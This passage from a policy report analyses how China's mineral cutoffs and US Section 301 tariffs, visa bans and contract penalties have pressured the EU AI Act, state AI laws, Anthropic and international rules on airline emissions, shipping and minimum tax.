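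The overall share also doesn't show how much Japan depends on China for the materials that matter most. Japan had reduced its reliance mainly in light rare earths, but in 2026 China withheld the heavy rare earths dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. The G7 countries have now promised to depend on no single country for more than 60% of their rare earths by 2030. Japan had already reached that figure in 2023, but that did not prevent the present shortage. The tungsten supply is more encouraging, because Mitsubishi Materials already gets about 70% of its tungsten from scrap, which has reduced the disruption.

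China has done best when it demanded something small and easily reversed. In October 2025 it wanted Washington to suspend a rule less than two weeks old, and Washington did so within a month. The Dutch order on Nexperia was also new, and the government could suspend it without changing any law. By contrast, the gallium and germanium licences of 2023 had no visible effect on the main American chip controls, which Washington tightened that October and again in December 2024. To satisfy China, Takaichi would have to take back a public statement about national security, and a leader who expects more disputes with China has good reason not to. Russia's cuts to Europe's gas supplies in 2022 similarly failed to end European support for Ukraine.

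Some of a cutoff's effect may be hidden. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had been told to avoid tough new controls on China while trade talks continued. If fear of another magnet shortage prompted that instruction, China influenced American policy without cutting off anything further. Washington's new chip restrictions of November 2026 suggest the effect was temporary, or at least limited.

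The record suggests that cutoffs can win narrow concessions in the first weeks, when factories are closing and no substitute exists. Over several years they mostly push buyers towards other suppliers, although buyers of heavy rare earths have not managed to switch even after 15 years of warning. Just Security points out that once a target starts to diversify, the coercing state knows its leverage will shrink, so it has a reason to use more of it early. Governments that announce a chip rule together with a plan for new refineries would therefore be most vulnerable in the years before those refineries open.

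## How has the United States penalised digital and AI rules it opposes?

The United States imports more goods than any other country and uses access to its market as leverage, much as China uses minerals. Its main legal tool is now Section 301, its law against unfair foreign trade practices. Most of the rules it has penalised concern competition, online speech or tax. Two disputes are closer to AI safety, one over the EU's AI Act and a domestic one over limits on military AI.

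### How a Section 301 case works

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) can open a Section 301 case on its own initiative or at a company's request. It has to allege that a foreign government is denying American rights under a trade agreement, or that a foreign policy or practice burdens American commerce. The law does not limit the scope of investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026). Commerce includes services and investment, so a fine on a search engine can qualify.

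USTR publishes a notice, asks the foreign government for consultations, invites written comments, and often holds a hearing. It generally has 12 months to reach a finding. If it finds a breach of a trade agreement, or a practice that is "unjustifiable", the law normally requires it to act. If the practice is only unreasonable or discriminatory, USTR can choose whether to act. To impose tariffs, it publishes a proposed list of products and tariff rates, takes more comments, and issues a final notice.

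USTR can complete a case in much less than 12 months. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. A stopgap tariff of 10% could last only 150 days, until late July. In March USTR opened a case against 60 economies for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. Those economies supply over 99% of American imports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Section 301 Tariffs to Address Forced Labor* (2026). Comments closed on 15 April and the hearing began on 28 April, according to Dorsey's *Opportunity to Comment Section 301* (2026). On 23 July USTR announced final tariffs of 10% to 12.5%, which took effect as the stopgap expired. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* reported that some governments reacted little because their rate hardly changed. The similar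 rates and the timing suggest that the administration had settled on the tariff before it heard the evidence. Two small businesses made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 24 July.

The United States can also use a case as a threat after it ends. USTR can bring back tariffs from suspended or even terminated cases under certain conditions, according to Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026).

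### Why wine growers pay for a digital tax

France has taxed the digital revenue of large technology companies at 3% since 2019. The US Trade Representative opened a case in July 2019 and found in December that the tax discriminated against American firms. It proposed tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne, cheese and handbags. After the comment period, it chose a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of cosmetics, soap and handbags. It then suspended the tariffs while governments negotiated a global tax deal, and France kept its tax.

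Champagne producers had no say in that tax, but tariffs apply only to goods, and Europe has few large digital companies for Washington to target in return. Section 301 does not require the targets to have any connection with the dispute, as TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) pointed out. USTR can therefore pick exporters who will complain loudly to their own government. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant interviewed by 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, described this as opening a second battlefield in trade and considered it the law's most damaging feature.

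Tariffs also let Washington do far more damage than the original rule did. The EU sells the United States more than €500 billion of goods a year. Adding one percentage point to the tariffs on all of them would cost over €5 billion a year, about six times the fine the EU imposed on Google in July 2026. American importers and their customers would bear part of that cost.

USTR can also penalise services. In December 2025 it threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets, including the software company SAP and Mistral AI, Europe's leading AI model developer, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. A country that wants its own AI industry might worry more about penalties on AI companies than about tariffs on wine. Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate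 Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, also stress that the law offers many remedies besides tariffs, though they recommend it as a last resort.

### The dispute of 2026

In mid-June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped its digital tax. On 26 June he extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. Binkley (2026, *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*) noted that it was unclear how he would carry this out. The threat came a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with Washington, according to Stan (2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). That deal caps American tariffs on most European goods at 15% and does not cover digital taxes.

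The next clash concerned a fine of €890 million (about $1 billion) that the European Commission, the EU's executive, imposed on Google on 23 July under the Digital Markets Act. The Act sets extra competition rules for the largest online platforms. The Commission found that Google favoured its own services, such as shopping and hotel listings, in search results and prevented app developers from steering users to cheaper offers outside its app store. It gave Google 60 days to change both practices or face further fines.

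Two days before the fine, Stanciuc reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026) that members of Congress wanted a Section 301 case. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer responded within hours of the fine. He said Washington had been trying to settle its concerns through talks, but that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026).

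On 24 July Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation into European fines on American technology companies, predicting "a substantial TARIFF" and saying the fines would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The Commission replied the same day that it welcomed dialogue but would preserve its regulatory "autonomy" (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*). It had also decided not to retaliate against the forced-labour tariffs, reasoning that they stayed within the 15% cap. It did not use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 regulation that allows joint countermeasures.

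Trump's announcement did not itself open a case. Three days later, TrendForce noted that USTR had still not published the formal notice, and Washington does not appear to have imposed any tariff over the fine since. It could act faster against digital taxes by reviving the dormant investigations from Trump's first term. In August the United States also attacked European rules on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains. The EU had already narrowed those laws under pressure from businesses, but Washington said it had not gone far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

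On 25 November, USTR separately proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, China and Japan, after an eight-month investigation into subsidised factory output. *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026) reported that the tariffs need a public hearing first and may not take effect until January. Europe could soon face higher tariffs that have nothing to do with Google, although the US may seek concessions on digital rules from governments that want relief.

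### Canada withdrew its tax and the EU kept its laws

Canada gave in to a similar threat within two days. Its digital services tax, backdated to 2022, took 3% of large companies' revenue from Canadian users. American companies were due to make a first payment of about $2 billion on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Late on 29 June Canada announced that it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed.

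The concession gained Canada little. On 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%. In October he ended the talks again, this time over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario. A European government could reasonably have concluded that giving way invites further demands, a fear that Drezner expects mainly between rivals.

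The EU was firmer in public. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and export controls against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate its own territory, according to The Irish Times' *EU stands its ground on digital rules despite Trump warning* (2025). That November, Washington made relief from its steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on digital concessions, as Agence Europe's *Washington ties any opening on steel and aluminium trade to EU concessions* reported. The following April, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, still told Euronews (2026), "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk."

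It is harder to judge whether American pressure has changed how the EU applies those laws. MLex reported that the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising business in early September 2025 when objections from Šefčovič and the US Justice Department halted the decision. The Commission denied this and said it had not yet taken a decision (Agence Europe, *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*). It fined Google about $3.5 billion within days, so any delay caused by American pressure lasted less than a week. Trump threatened a Section 301 case over this fine too (Fortnam 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*).

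The fine of July 2026 was also small compared with the legal maximum. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $403 billion the year before, so the Commission could have imposed about $40 billion. It imposed a fortieth of that. The Commission may have been avoiding a trade war or may have thought the amount proportionate. The EU and the United States have also begun a "digital dialogue". Critics think it gives Washington a privileged channel for softening how Brussels applies its rules to American companies, according to Gay Pages SA's *Google fine ‘creates uncertainty’ for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says* (2026).

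Trade explains a good part of the difference between Canada and the EU. Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while the EU sends about a fifth of the goods it exports outside the bloc. Hirschman thought this kind of concentration made a country vulnerable. Canada could also back down more easily, because its government could announce the end of a tax that had hardly begun, while the Commission can't repeal a European law without the Parliament and a majority of member states. But trade exposure isn't the whole explanation. Britain is smaller than the EU and has kept its 2% digital tax since 2020, although Meyers (2025) argued in *The EU must keep digital policy off the table* that it had shifted some of its other digital policies to appease Trump.

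### Visa bans and a warning to American companies

Besides tariffs, which punish a whole economy, Washington has used entry bans to punish individuals. In August 2025 the State Department told its diplomats to build support abroad for repealing or amending the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content online, according to a cable quoted by PYMNTS. On 23 December, less than three weeks after the EU fined the social network X under that law, the department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the law. The other four ran organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

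One of those four, Imran Ahmed, lived in the United States as a permanent resident. He sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The others had no such protection. A visa ban has almost no downside for Washington, and a retired commissioner can tolerate one. It could matter more to an AI safety researcher or a regulator's technical expert whose work depends on visiting laboratories and conferences in California.

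The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, put pressure on companies instead. In August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. He warned that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' privacy to comply with foreign rules, and he named the Digital Services Act and two British laws. He argued that a company deceives its customers if it promises them secure messages and then weakens the encryption because a foreign government asked.

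This works like a mild blocking statute. It attaches an American penalty to some ways of obeying foreign law, though it doesn't forbid companies to obey it. A platform can usually avoid the conflict by applying the European rule only to European users. An AI developer may find that harder, because retraining a model to meet a European safety requirement also changes it for American users. The developer could train or adjust a separate version for Europe, but at some extra cost.

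### Did American pressure weaken the EU AI Act?

The AI Act applies in stages. In November 2025, nine months before its largest group of duties was due to apply, the Commission proposed delaying some of them as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
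| Bans on uses such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The negotiators also reduced some paperwork for smaller companies. They added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, so not all of the amendments loosened the law.

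There is some evidence that Washington contributed. Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and the Commission dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI the same week. In April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Shortly before the Commission proposed the delay, the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act. Later that month Thomas reported in *EU To Dilute Digital Act Despite Tough Words* that the Commission would probably keep trying to calm American concerns about its two laws on online platforms.

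European companies wanted the delay too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had criticised the burden of EU technology rules in a report to the Commission in September 2024, before Trump's re-election. The European standards bodies were also late with the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, so a manufacturer could have faced the duties without knowing how to meet them.

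Which rules the EU delayed is probably better evidence of its reasons than who lobbied. American companies dominate general-purpose models, and the American letter of April 2025 concerned the rules for these models. The EU did not delay those rules, which are also the part of the Act closest to AI safety in the sense of preventing disasters. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses, which European hospitals, banks and machine makers have to follow alongside their American suppliers. This fits European lobbying better than American coercion, although American pressure may have made the Commission readier to listen. If the delay was a concession to Washington, it did not work well, because the United States tied steel tariffs to digital rules only five days after the Commission proposed the delay.

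The American complaint about the Act is mostly that its cost falls mainly on American companies. Nagrath (2026) gives the fullest version in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, seven are American and only one is European. American chatbots get more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, while Chinese ones get 0.03%. Nagrath argues that the Act therefore costs Chinese companies less, and that they can spend the savings on catching up.

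Nagrath also objects that the Act bases fines on a company's worldwide revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, and it expected about $13 billion a year from AI. The Act's highest fine, 7% of revenue for banned uses, would be $19.7 billion, more than Microsoft expected to earn from AI in a year. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, 3% of revenue, would be about $8.5 billion.

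The EU responds that it treats all companies alike. Mistral has to document its models just as OpenAI does. American companies pay most of the compliance costs because they make most of the sales, and a Chinese company that won a large share of the market would have to pay as well. Fines are based on worldwide revenue because a fine based only on European AI sales would hardly deter a company that earns its money elsewhere. But the same rule can still affect some companies more than others, and European politicians face less opposition at home to a law whose cost falls mostly on foreigners. This makes retaliation more likely, though it doesn't make the AI Act a disguised trade barrier.

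### Penalties against American states

The Trump administration also opposes AI laws inside the United States. Its allies in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order with the same aim. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose part of their share of a $42 billion broadband programme. The order also called for the FTC to explain when a state law requiring changes to a model's truthful answers would force companies to deceive consumers, which is close to the argument Ferguson had made about foreign laws.

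Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so the order instead works like economic coercion between countries. A state can keep its rule if it is willing to lose the money. New York was willing, and its governor signed a safety law for developers of the most powerful models the following week.

Colorado conceded more. The order had singled out its law against discrimination by AI systems, which was due to take effect in June 2026. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against the law, and in May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in 2027. Local critics had a large part in this, as in Europe. Colorado's governor had voiced doubts when he signed the original law in 2024, and the legislature had postponed it once.

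### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States imposed its clearest penalty for an AI safety measure on an American company, Anthropic. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms of use barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to give up those two limits.

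The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto operations. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the law did not yet account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened both to compel the company under the Defense Production Act and to exclude it as a security risk. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is indispensable and the second that it is dangerous.

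On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a term meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. The label also requires defence contractors to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, so it threatened far more revenue than Anthropic's own Pentagon contract was worth. The Pentagon had a substitute within hours, when OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said that its contract contained similar limits.

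Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued its two designations under different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning the government had punished the company for its public criticism. She reasoned that if the Pentagon had only distrusted Claude, it could have stopped using the model. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology during a war. It heard full arguments in May. Under the two rulings, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies while the litigation continued, but was shut out of Pentagon contracts.

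Anthropic was able to keep both limits throughout, at considerable cost, because most of its revenue came from private customers and it could ask a judge to examine the government's motive. A foreign regulator facing a Section 301 case has much less protection. American courts can check whether USTR followed the law, as the small businesses are asking them to do over the forced-labour tariffs, but a foreign government has no free-speech right to invoke in those courts.

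## Which international rules gave way to retaliation?

Canada could withdraw its digital tax in a weekend because no other government had a say in it. A rule that many states adopt together is harder to repeal, but a retaliating state can pressure its supporters into abandoning it one at a time. Since 2012 three such rules have given way, wholly or in part: the EU's emissions charge on foreign airlines, a climate plan for shipping, and the global minimum tax on large companies. None of them concerns AI, but like most AI safety rules, each called for a limited group of firms to bear a cost for a benefit spread over many countries.

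| | Airline charge | Shipping framework | Minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Airlines pay for emissions on all flights to and from the EU | Ships pay for emissions above a limit | Large groups pay at least 15% in every country |
| Main objectors | China, the US, India, Russia | The US, Saudi Arabia, Russia | The US |
| Threat | Held-up Airbus orders, bans on complying | Tariffs, port fees, visa limits, sanctions | Higher US taxes on foreign companies and investors |
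| First to yield | The European Commission | China, India and several countries with large ship registers | The other G7 governments |
| What survived | The charge on flights within Europe, plus a weaker global scheme | The 2050 target and an outline for new talks | The tax on groups based outside the US, plus domestic top-up taxes |

### The charge on foreign airlines

From January 2012, the EU required airlines to hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted on flights to or from EU airports, including the parts over Siberia or the Atlantic. Airlines received 85% of the allowances free and owed €100 for each tonne they failed to cover. China's airline association expected the charge to cost its members about 800 million yuan ($125 million) in the first year.

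Foreign governments argued that the EU had no right to charge for emissions outside its airspace. US airlines had sued over this, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld the charge in December 2011. Two months later, China forbade its airlines to take part in the EU scheme without government permission, and 23 governments signed a declaration in Moscow that listed possible countermeasures, such as extra charges on European airlines.

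In March 2012 Airbus's parent company said that Beijing was withholding approval for orders of 45 long-haul aircraft. The orders were worth about $12 billion, almost a hundred times what the charge would cost Chinese airlines in a year. Airbus neither set nor paid the charge, but it joined several European airlines in asking the leaders of France, Germany, Britain and Spain, where it has its main factories, to find a compromise.

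On 12 November 2012 the Commission suspended the charge for flights into and out of Europe, five months before airlines had to hand in their first allowances. It cited progress at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, which had just set up a group to work on a global scheme. The Senate had passed the American blocking statute against the charge in September, and President Obama signed it two weeks after the suspension.

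The suspension was supposed to last a year. In 2013 the Commission tried to bring back a smaller charge, covering only the part of each long-haul flight inside European airspace, but Britain, France and Germany opposed it. In March 2014 China released 27 of the Airbus orders. The law that passed in April exempted long-haul flights entirely. The original charge would have covered about 210 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while the charge on flights within Europe covered about 54 million in 2013.

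ICAO's members agreed on their global scheme in 2016. It requires airlines to buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, but only for the industry's emissions above a baseline, which is now 85% of the 2019 level. Taking part is voluntary until 2027, and China and India have stayed out. Still, governments had given ICAO the task in 1997, and it produced no such scheme until the EU threatened to act alone. The EU's charge may have helped push ICAO to agree on one, even though the charge itself failed.

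### The shipping framework

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has 176 members with one vote each. In 2023 they agreed to bring shipping's emissions to net zero by about 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was their plan for doing so. It would set two limits on emissions per unit of fuel energy and tighten both every year. A ship would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. Mongabay's *Nations delay vote on shipping decarbonization rules after fierce US resistance* (2025) reported that the IMO expected to collect $11 billion to $13 billion a year. The money would go into a fund to reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries.

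President Trump objected to any "global taxes". *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) cites an estimate that the plan would cost about $15 per American per year by 2030. The paper also points to a commercial interest, because the United States is the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas and wants the rules to favour the gas as a ship fuel.

American diplomats walked out of the talks in April 2025 and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that backed the framework. Countries approved it anyway, by 63 votes to 16 with 24 abstentions. By October, three members of Trump's cabinet said they were considering port fees, sanctions, visa limits and anticompetition investigations against supporting countries. For *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, Friedman, Bearak and Smialek interviewed nine diplomats about what happened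 in private. American officials told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would no longer be allowed ashore in American ports, and told Caribbean diplomats that they could be barred from the United States. The administration denied making personal threats or intimidating anyone, but acknowledged that it had derailed the deal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had personally spoken to officials in about 20 countries.

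Adopting the framework required a two-thirds majority of the parties to the IMO's air pollution rules, but its opponents avoided that vote. On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year, which needed only a simple majority. Mongabay explained that 27 delegations with no vote on the framework could vote on this motion because it was procedural. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent, so it would have failed if four supporters had voted against it instead.

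China, India, Colombia and Kenya had supported the framework in April but voted for the delay in October. So did Liberia, Panama and the Bahamas, according to a Climate Home News report that Littlebunker (2025) reposted. These three are large flag states, countries where foreign owners register their ships. Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained. Several Pacific islands moved the other way. They had abstained in April because they thought the plan too weak, but backed it in October, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025).

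Flag states had influence beyond their votes because states with over half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Liberia and Panama together register about a third of the world's tonnage, so their support was hard to replace. They were also easy to hurt, because both are small countries whose registries depend on ships being able to call at American ports.

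The framework seemed to recover in 2026. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said in May that the talks were "back on track", and the plan survived another round in September largely intact (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). But the United States still opposed it. Laura DiBella, who chairs its Federal Maritime Commission, told an industry convention in November that any alternative must have a single emissions target, voluntary compliance and no IMO fund. Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026) reported her agency's estimate that the framework would cost shipping between $53 billion and $265 billion a year. Even the lower figure is more than four times what the IMO expected the fund to collect, though the estimate may also include the cost of more expensive fuel.

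The IMO's environment committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 without holding the postponed vote. DiBella told the Financial Times she had warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan, according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026). Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the issue at the expense of unity could make it harder to put the rules into practice later.

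The meeting produced a three-page outline. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that it would replace the two limits with a single one that splits in two at an unspecified date. Companies that miss their targets could also invest in clean shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Ships would have to comply from January 2030, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), and governments will negotiate a new legal text in April 2027. The United States has therefore won part of what it asked for. A price on emissions and a central fund both remain possible, and the EU still applies its own emissions rules to ships that use its ports.

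### The global minimum tax

In October 2021 more than 130 countries, including the United States, agreed that multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax in every country where they operate. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside a deduction for staff and buildings, the shortfall is €10 million. The low-tax country can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can collect it. If that country doesn't either, the other countries where the group operates split it.

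That backstop addressed free riding, because a government that refused to tax its own companies would gain nothing for them and would give the revenue to other governments. But it also let foreign governments tax American companies under a rule that Congress had never passed.

Trump declared on his first day back in office that the agreement had no force in the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Section 899, soon known as the "revenge tax". It would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries that applied the backstop or a digital tax. The rate would have risen by five percentage points a year, to as much as 20 points above normal.

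On 26 June Treasury Secretary Bessent announced an understanding with the other G7 countries and asked Congress to drop the provision, which it did. Two days later the G7 confirmed that US-based groups would be exempt from both the top-up taxes collected by headquarters countries and the backstop. In January 2026, 147 countries and territories agreed to the exemption.

The US government argued that it already had a minimum tax on foreign profits. But the American version averages a group's taxes across countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset very low ones in Bermuda. Low-tax countries can still charge American subsidiaries a domestic top-up tax, but they have less reason to. Previously, if Ireland didn't collect the money, another government would. That is no longer true for American groups, so a country that wants to attract investment could be tempted to drop the tax. Governments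 have agreed to review the effects by 2029.

### Did the threats cause the retreats?

The minimum tax is the clearest case, because the G7 countries openly granted the exemption in exchange for the withdrawal of Section 899. They might have got a better deal by waiting. Foreigners own trillions of dollars of American shares and bonds, and banks and foreign-owned employers in the United States were lobbying hard against Section 899. The Senate had already delayed it and lowered the maximum increase to 15 percentage points. The G7 governments made the deal without knowing whether the rest would become law.

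In April 2025 the shipping framework won 63 of the 79 votes cast, or 80%. In October only 49 of the 106 governments that voted chose to carry on, and even with all 21 abstainers they would have made up 55%, well short of two-thirds. The text had hardly changed, but the threats had become specific and personal. The comparison is rough, since more delegations could vote in October and a vote for delay was not always a vote against the plan. Delegates disagreed about what the result meant. Argus's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some said it amounted to a rejection, while others blamed "outside pressures" more than doubts about the text.

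The witnesses also have motives to overstate the effect of the threats. Diplomats who lost a vote would rather blame bullying than their own failure to persuade, and Wright was taking credit in front of a friendly audience. But the motion passed so narrowly that the threats only had to change four votes to decide the outcome, and it is hard to believe they didn't change that many.

They explain China's vote less well. Beijing had just announced sweeping rare-earth controls, so it was hardly afraid of a quarrel with Washington over port fees. It may have wanted to avoid another dispute before Xi met Trump at the end of that month. By December 2026, Carbon Brief again counted China among the framework's supporters.

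Support for the framework was also weaker than the April vote suggested. BIMCO, a large shipowners' association, argued in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that many states with strong views had abstained in that vote. Poorer countries in particular worried about the cost. Dialogue Earth reported an estimate by University College London researchers that transport costs for global trade could rise by around 5% in 2028 and at least 20% by 2035. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea, which depend on imports, wanted to know how the fund would distribute its money, but nobody could tell them. American threats may have worked best on governments that already had such doubts.

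Cost explains little in the airline case. The charge would have added a few euros to most tickets, and European governments had accepted it with little trouble in 2008. The Commission's explanation is not very convincing either, because the EU gave up about three quarters of its scheme when ICAO had only set up a discussion group in return. It is more telling that in 2013, while China was still holding back some Airbus orders, the countries that blocked the smaller charge included three of Airbus's four home governments.

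All three rules had legal weaknesses. Governments disputed whether the EU could charge for emissions over other countries, whether a pollution treaty could set up a fund, and whether tax treaties allowed the minimum tax's backstop. But when governments retreated, no court had ruled against any of the rules. The EU's court had upheld the airline charge, and the IMO's lawyers had advised that the pollution treaty could contain the framework if its members wanted. Several delegations were still arguing in November 2026 that mandatory payments fell outside that treaty, according to *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026). Legal doubts seem to have mattered mainly because they gave governments that already wanted to back down a respectable reason to do so.

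Industry opposition cannot explain every case, because an industry that wants a rule can still lose it if the threats are aimed at someone else. Airlines on both sides fought the EU's charge, but the main associations of shipowners and container lines supported the shipping framework. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reported that 107 shipping organisations urged governments before the 2026 meeting to agree on global rules, because they feared a patchwork of regional ones.

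### What left these rules exposed

In each case, the retaliation mainly threatened people and companies that had little to do with the rule, and nobody had planned to compensate them. China retaliated against an aircraft maker over a charge on airlines. The United States threatened sailors, ship registries and foreign investors. The shipping fund would have helped poorer countries with the costs of the framework, but not with American port fees. The G7 countries had no joint response to Section 899.

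Compensating Airbus might have been affordable. Airlines usually pay well below list price, so the $12 billion of held-up Airbus orders was perhaps worth $6 billion in sales. At a profit margin of 10%, Airbus would have lost about $600 million if China had cancelled every aircraft. France, Germany, Britain and Spain could have guaranteed that sum together, but they would have found it harder to promise Airbus that China would not buy from Boeing for the next 20 years.

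The retreats also came early. The EU suspended its charge before any airline had handed in an allowance, the IMO postponed its framework before adopting it, and the G7 exempted American groups before most of them had faced the backstop. At that stage, nobody depends on the revenue and few companies have spent much on complying. All three rules gave way, so we can't tell from them whether rules that survived had the same weaknesses.

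Exemptions could weaken an AI safety rule more than they weakened these rules. A carbon charge that covers a quarter of the original emissions still does about a quarter of the good, and a minimum tax that exempts American groups still raises money from other groups. A limit on dangerous AI training might fail with a similar exemption, because most developers of the largest models are American and a single exempt laboratory could build the system that the rule was meant to prevent.

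On the other hand, a rule on AI chips needs only the few governments that control the chokepoints, not two-thirds of more than a hundred. Their partners could work out in advance what each would lose and how to make up for it. But a retaliator would also have fewer governments to persuade. It might need only one to defeat a chip control, compared with several in the shipping vote.

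## Which alliances kept their controls in place under pressure?

The rules on airlines, shipping and tax gave way so early that they are poor evidence of what makes a coalition last. Two groups of states have kept export controls in place for years despite lost trade and frequent quarrels. The United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994, and a coalition of 38 countries began restricting sales to Russia in 2022. Both groups wanted to weaken a military opponent, so their controls are more like today's chip controls than a safety rule that binds everyone.

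### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950 and eventually had 17 members: most of NATO, plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, doubted that its members had ever put their agreement in writing. They kept their export control lists and meetings secret, partly because some governments would have had trouble defending an embargo at home.

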